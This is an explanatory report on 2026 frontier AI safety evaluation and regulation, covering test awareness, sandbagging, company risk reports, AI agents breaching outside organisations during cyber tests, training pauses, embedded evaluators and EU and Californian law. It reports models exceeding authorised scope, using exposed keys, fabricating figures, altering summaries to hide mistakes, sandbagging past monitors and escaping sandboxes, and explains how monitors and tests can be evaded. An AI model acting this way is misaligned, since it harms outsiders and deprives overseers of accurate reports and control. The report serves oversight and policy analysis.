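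Tests of a model's intentions are affected more. Evaluators give the model an opportunity to misbehave and observe what it does, but a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 1,000 tests, or 0.5%, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the tests, all 5 cases came from the other 500, so it misbehaved in 1% of the tests it didn't recognise. If it recognised 98%, the 5 cases came from just 20 tests, and that rate is 25%. Evaluators therefore can't interpret the observed rate without knowing how often the model recognised the tests.

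They usually estimate this by counting how often a model mentions being tested, which can be misleading. In its February report, Anthropic noted that the variant of Opus 4.6 that refused less also mentioned tests less. It suspected that both versions recognised tests equally often, at a "low but nontrivial rate", and that the original mentioned them more because it tends to do so when refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, made such remarks especially often.

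The problem seems to have grown since Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of its situational awareness tasks in 2025, though later measurements used different models and methods. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo Research's samples. If it never misbehaved in those samples, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest would be about 1.7 to 2 times the overall rate. If it also behaved well in samples where it recognised the test without saying so, the rate in the remaining samples would be higher still.

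Test awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret, because a model may attack something it believes isn't real. During one of Anthropic's security tests, which accidentally gave models access to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that it wasn't, and that it still took offensive actions when researchers altered the transcript to make a simulation less plausible. A model's remarks about being in a test are therefore weak evidence of what it believes and do little to excuse its actions.

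Sandbagging has also become harder to detect, as OpenAI found when its monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately bad answers. Even a weak monitor might still catch a model that sandbags repeatedly. If the monitor had a 10% chance of catching each bad answer, independently of the others, a model that gave 40 of them would have a 98.5% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^40). But that independence is doubtful, because a model that has found a good way to hide one bad answer can use it for all of them. Evaluators would also have to distinguish the few true alarms from false ones.

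### The novel-weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately funded team with expert support. Now the model has to "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise such a project needs, meaning that a well-funded team could use it for work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

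Anthropic explains only that the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about. A decent argument for the change is that almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists, so the old threshold could have covered models that barely changed what an attacker could achieve. If a shortage of specialists is what prevents these attacks, a model that removes the shortage matters most. Evaluators can also compare a model's work with that of specialists, whereas nobody has defined how much help counts as significant.

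But the new threshold leaves out other ways a model could help. If a team already has a leading specialist, a model that lets that person finish in one year instead of four has helped significantly without replacing anyone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts a model replacing scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering no others. Meta had moved in the opposite direction in April by broadening its thresholds.

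The timing makes the change look worse, because Anthropic narrowed the threshold seven weeks after publishing its analysis of Mythos Preview, a model that thezvi considers several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6. He expects companies to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, but argues that they should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross it. The dates alone don't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company also made the threshold easier to reach by including weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, instead of only those that could do damage "far beyond" it.

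Less depends on this threshold than before. In 2025 Anthropic expected the equivalent threshold to require ASL-4 protections. In version 3, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to tell policymakers about specific threats. But it recommends that the industry as a whole have enough security and resistance to jailbreaks to stop well-resourced attackers. As long as Anthropic can say that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to report whether it meets that recommendation itself.

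### The report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which came later. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan a broad slowdown.

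Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest released model in the report. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates with about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates its ability because Anthropic built the model for internal work.

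The evidence on automated research has weakened since February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the risk is rated low, but with noticeably less confidence, because the best tests have saturated. In February, Anthropic called this risk very low in its summary, though it also used "low" in the text. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes AI has significantly sped up its research, but has not yet doubled its speed.

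That is hard to reconcile with the February survey, in which the typical employee already claimed to get twice as much done with a weaker model. Either employees overestimate their gains, as METR suspected, or coding and analysis are faster but research is now held up by something else, such as access to chips. Either explanation is a reason not to use staff surveys to measure the pace of research. The survey also compares work with AI to work without it, while the July policy compares progress with an expected and a past rate, so Anthropic could work twice as fast as it would without AI and still not cross the policy's threshold.

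For misalignment, Anthropic replaced the February argument with a more formal one. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, it considers:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. The last one is especially difficult for unknown misalignment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault, and safeguards normally fail to prevent 10% of the harm. Multiplying gives 0.1% of the possible harm. But if the fault has escaped every test, it may well escape the monitors too. If they then fail to prevent 80% of the harm, the risk is eight times as high.

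Anthropic's case depends heavily on its claim that current models probably lack strong covert abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also expects that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it often enough for someone to notice at least once. thezvi objects that Anthropic overlooked open internet access in its security tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He also disagrees with Anthropic's view that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines the alignment tests. He argues that a dangerously misaligned model has more reason to use this awareness to hide its misalignment, which makes the tests least reliable for the models they are meant to detect.

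Anthropic's individual claims together imply a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it was less certain of those claims. This is a sensible use of a report that considers all the evidence together, since no single test score would have warranted the change. Despite his objections, thezvi thinks "low" is about right, and he credits Anthropic with disclosing several alarming facts it could have withheld.

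In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, partly because its classifiers blocked dangerous answers. But the classifiers were not running on a large set of chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, which undermines the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this lapse as the most serious disclosure in the August report. No test of a model's ability could have revealed the lapse, and Anthropic didn't know about it in February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. The next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

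## The 2026 breaches during testing and the new checks on training

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Several of that summer's incidents happened during evaluations in which companies gave their models hacking exercises to find out how dangerous the models were. Some of the models attacked real organisations outside the exercises.

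### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The agents were taking a test of cyber abilities and ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI has said was not Astra.

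METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. If that is right, the test's scoring gave the agents a reason to attack.

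AI developers call this reward hacking when it happens in training. A model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. In a programming exercise the result may be useless code, but a model with strong hacking skills may break into somebody's computers.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, the internal use of its frontier models and its most advanced training runs. Safety frameworks are meant to match safeguards to ability in this way, but a company that underestimates a model's ability also goes without the safeguards that might have corrected the estimate.

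California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That count is an allegation, but OpenAI has admitted to more than one incident.

### Breaches in other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found similar cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

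Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported incidents. They and Anthropic did so months after the events, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular also assessed Astra for OpenAI. Few firms can run tests of this kind, so a mistake at one can affect several developers. Google's closest case is the attempt to break into Epoch AI's website, but the link to Gemini 4 Argon is unverified.

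On 16 September OpenAI described six more cases involving its own models. In October 2025 it was testing how well a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite it. In April 2026 a group of agents was told to use only local files, but one shared files with the others through a public website. GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during its training to cover up mistakes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. These cases look minor next to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI warned that they don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Still, OpenAI's models had been exceeding their instructions during tests for at least nine months before the attack.

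OpenAI published a disclosure procedure along with the six cases. Any employee can report unexpected behaviour by a model, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate. OpenAI can publish a case before it has found a fix.

### What the frameworks required before release

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in force in July 2026, required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The most relevant rule, on misbehaviour by models rated High in cybersecurity, had to be met before wide internal use. An isolated test is not really wide internal use, so the rule probably didn't cover it.

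OpenAI also did not track the behaviour itself as a danger. When it adopted version 2, it listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, and was still developing threat models and tests for them. Neither category had a threshold that could have required safeguards in July.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers the company's duties under European and Californian law, had a similar limit. It applied to models that OpenAI had deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Agents that escape from a test arguably get around oversight, but OpenAI could answer that it had not deployed a model it was only testing.

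Other companies had stricter rules on timing. METR's comparison of company policies lists commitments to test models during training, as well as before and after deployment. Microsoft runs its benchmarks during pretraining, and Anthropic has 30 days to analyse an internal model that it finds significantly riskier. But more capability tests would not have prevented the breaches and might have led to more of them, since the models did the damage while taking tests. The companies had no rule setting the conditions for running a dangerous test. They had written most of their security rules to prevent theft of the weights and had given much less attention to containing the model.

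Outside testing was also tied to releases. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. A few months before the breach, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, with the models' unedited reasoning and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically, regardless of what the companies released. Such an assessment can cover an unreleased model, but a test that goes wrong within three days could easily fall between two rounds.

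### The pauses of summer and autumn

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the breaches. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its pauses up to 18 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes Anthropic's pauses.

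| When | Company | What stopped | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Staff cleared each job individually under new controls |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Each job had to meet the rules |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | OpenAI needed to harden its research systems and extend monitoring |
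| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | The pause followed breaches in its own evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got unauthorised internet access |

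Only the pause of 7 August began with a capability evaluation. Breaches and doubts about how the models would behave prompted most of the others, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework had no threshold for either. Several of the pauses had no fixed end. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This condition is more useful than a fixed date, though OpenAI also decides when the work meets it.

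Anthropic bases its risk reports partly on external cyber evaluations, so during the halt it learned less about what its models could do. Halting them for a few weeks was probably still justified, because wanting to know a model's score is not a good enough reason to run a test that might harm outsiders. The halt would have been harder to defend if it had lasted through the launch of a much stronger model.

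The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the incident, in which the model contacted an outside chatbot. This was a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack had ended. But the model, which was still in training, reached the internet about a month after OpenAI wrote in August that it was designing its controls so that one failure would not be enough to let that happen.

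OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says that most of the document dates to 2023, which understates how much OpenAI changed in 2025. The new version had apparently not come out by 16 November, when Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework's combination of automated tests and deeper expert assessments. OpenAI has meanwhile explained its new requirements in a series of posts, which cover training in more detail than the old framework but do not replace it.

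### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

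A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished model, because the model changes while the company is relying on the argument. Testing a checkpoint shows what the model was like when staff saved that copy. A week later, the model may have new abilities or have learned that cheating is rewarded. Developers therefore need evidence about the training process and the containment as well as test results.

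The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI's guidelines ask for:

- **Training data and rewards.** Developers should have both people and AI agents check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and should penalise models that try to exploit them.
- **Awareness of tests.** They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
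- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes, and every service the model could reach, using copies of the model in training. A safety analysis has to come first.
- **Records and intervention.** They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, watch for misaligned actions as they happen, and be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

The limit on test awareness is unusual and sensible. But if developers measure awareness by how often a model mentions being tested, they may be tempted, when a run gets close to the limit, to train the model to mention tests less often. The model might still recognise just as many tests.

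Testing a sandbox with a copy of the model has a weakness too. If the copy doesn't escape, the sandbox may be secure, the copy may not be capable enough yet, or it may have found a way out and not used it. OpenAI can make the last possibility less likely by using several different models, but it can't rule it out.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Still, part of the proposal became an internal rule within six weeks. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. OpenAI announced this rule together with Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35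 seconds of an instruction. Researchers run many small experiments, so most of these safety cases are presumably short or shared between jobs, and more like permits than the arguments an aircraft maker would write.

### The evidence at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now reviews models from training to release. A model goes through three stages and needs a safety review before moving to the next. The table combines this account with what OpenAI has published about its other tests and with the report in IT之家.

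| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet access | Attempts by its strongest models to break out; early alignment tests; monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, company messages, code and internal systems | Stronger evidence of alignment; controls and live monitoring against leaks and bypassed restrictions |
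| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Capability tests, attacks on the safeguards against misuse, alignment tests and monitoring |

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet rely fully on a model's alignment, so its safety argument relies mostly on containment. The argument depends more on alignment once employees start using the model for practical work, because they have to give it access to real systems. This order makes sense, since a model that behaves badly in a sandbox can do little harm if the sandbox holds, while the same behaviour on the company's network could be very damaging.

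OpenAI also measures what it calls monitorability, both during training and before deployment. This is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The measure is a useful addition to the older alignment tests because it concerns whether staff would notice a problem those tests had missed.

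OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. A company that accepts these burdens is probably serious about the checks, but outsiders still have few specific commitments to hold it to. The test at each stage is a judgement about whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision.

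### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. On 18 November OpenAI still named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards.

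Staying within scope means doing only what the user or developer has authorised. In one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, according to ITPro, a model that was supposed to find some earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

A capability test could hardly have stopped this release, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, at the framework's highest level for cyber attacks. A more capable successor would have been at the same level, and OpenAI could have argued that the same safeguards were enough. OpenAI needed alignment tests to find a reason to hold the new model back.

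The published accounts don't include a failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, a description of the tests or a pass mark. They also don't compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it had attacked unrelated projects in the British AI Security Institute's exercises. GPT-6.1 Astra may have done worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard in the three and a half weeks between the two decisions, when the September breach occurred. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't predict what a future model would have to do for OpenAI to hold it back.

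OpenAI still deserves credit for delaying a flagship product over behaviour that its written framework had no threshold for. The retest will be harder to interpret than the original test, because OpenAI will presumably train the model to stay within its scope. A better score could then mean that the model has learned to do so everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the test. Other releases continued in the meantime, including GPT-6 Cyber, whose launch OpenAI's *Safety* page lists on 5 November.

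### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for OpenAI that day, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can look at training records and unreleased models, which teams that test a model shortly before launch usually can't.

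OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. They worked on OpenAI's premises and devices, accompanied by its staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood were not free to disclose the redactions independently.

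The pilot produced useful findings in three weeks with two people, which is a good reason to do more of it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms in the table come mainly from thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length.

| Organisation | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
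| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and researchers | Nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
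| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment resembles an outside check of a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much less reassuring if a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning.

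Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI can limit access to some information for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

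Critics say this is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside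 collaboration, which may make other employees more cautious with the new assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September that may well require less than Altman had promised.

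The narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the missing Slack access. thezvi notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The main failure in July was of this kind, because OpenAI had decided not to monitor a model it had underestimated. An assessor who examines a single training run has no reason to look for runs that nobody is monitoring. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, on monitoring in general, would come closer to checking OpenAI's practices, but METR and OpenAI had not agreed on its scope.

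thezvi also doubts that Goodfire's work amounts to an independent assessment, since it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Overall he welcomes the agreements, because the organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but he does not accept that they fulfil the September pledge.

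Anthropic made its pledge first, and METR's reviews of its risk reports had already given outsiders some access to unpublished evidence. Its embedded programme offers less to judge so far. Boise State Public Radio, in its account of OpenAI's agreements, mentions only that Anthropic had said it would set one up, without naming evaluators or terms.

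## Evaluation duties in European and American law

Some regulators can now check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, which none of the four organisations it engaged in November 2026 will do. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Both laws build on voluntary promises that companies had already made at Seoul and elsewhere. The EU adds detailed requirements for the tests, while California leaves testing almost entirely to the company.

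### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a company to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The company must also try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

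Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The chairs who drafted the detailed safety rules said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the number of operations might soon become a poor way to identify those companies.

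The Act doesn't explain what a state-of-the-art evaluation is. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a company can comply. Following the Code is optional and doesn't conclusively prove compliance. A company that doesn't follow it has to show the European Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

Under the Code, a company must complete a full risk assessment before it first puts a model on the European market. During development and after release, it must also run lighter tests at trigger points that it sets and justifies in its framework, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. It must repeat the full assessment if its argument for the model's safety may no longer hold, for example after further training, a serious incident or an advance in testing methods. For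 its most capable models, it must update its report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, it will release a stronger model within a month, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

Under the Act, a company puts a model on the market when it first makes the model available there. Calling a release a preview, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro before these duties applied, probably wouldn't postpone the assessment today.

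Under the Code, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios could. They must also give the model the kinds of tools it is likely to have once deployed, and choose methods that make sandbagging less likely. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Most of this resembles what Anthropic has required of itself since 2024, but a regulator can now ask for the evidence.

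The company may then develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. To decide, it must divide each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for later improvements, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. But the company chooses the tiers, the size of the margin and the meaning of "acceptable", so the central weakness of the Seoul commitments remains.

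### Outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office

The Code goes furthest beyond the voluntary frameworks in its requirements for outside testing. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, as must the company's own staff. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as an answer to the complaint that companies evaluate their own models.

A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, which is very unlikely for a much stronger model. The second is when the company searched early for qualified testers, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few firms can run dangerous cyber tests, so a company might use the second exception quite often.

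Independent evaluators must not depend financially on the company. A fee for one evaluation presumably doesn't make a testing firm dependent, but a small firm that gets most of its income from two or three developers is a less clear case.

After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the researchers follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, the company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms give researchers more freedom than METR and Redwood had in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

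The company sends its full results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials check whether refusals or software faults lowered a score. The report is due by the model's release, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company provides a shorter interim report. The company publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

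### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, lists ten subjects on which the company must describe its approach, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set thresholds, specify tests or require audits, so a company could comply with it by publishing a very modest framework and following it.

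| | AI Act, for a company that follows the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Required, at a state-of-the-art standard | Left to the company's framework |
| Framework | Full version to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Published, with limited redactions |
| Following the framework | Required; the company reviews its own record at least once a year | Required; a breach can lead to a fine |
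| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | None required, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

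The two systems treat incidents differently, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July if the Code covered the unreleased model. SB 53 allows 15 days and covers fewer incidents. When nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, a company must report a model's behaviour only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' unauthorised message board meets that description.

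New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Microsoft's framework takes into account alongside the European and Californian rules. Unlike SB 53, the White House Accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage, by models at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

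OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

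The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work. It also said OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, its reply has a weakness. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, and it relied on indirect evidence to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. When it was uncertain about cyber ability, it had been cautious and assigned the High level. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

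SB 53 protects a company that makes a false statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. OpenAI's best defence is therefore that the framework never required the safeguards, which ambiguous wording makes easier to argue. In February, California's attorney general, the only official who can seek a fine, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lawsuit the attorney general filed in November concerns a loss of control over OpenAI's models, including in the attack on Hugging Face.

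### How OpenAI turned its policy into a legal document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy and includes practices that OpenAI says go beyond what the law requires.

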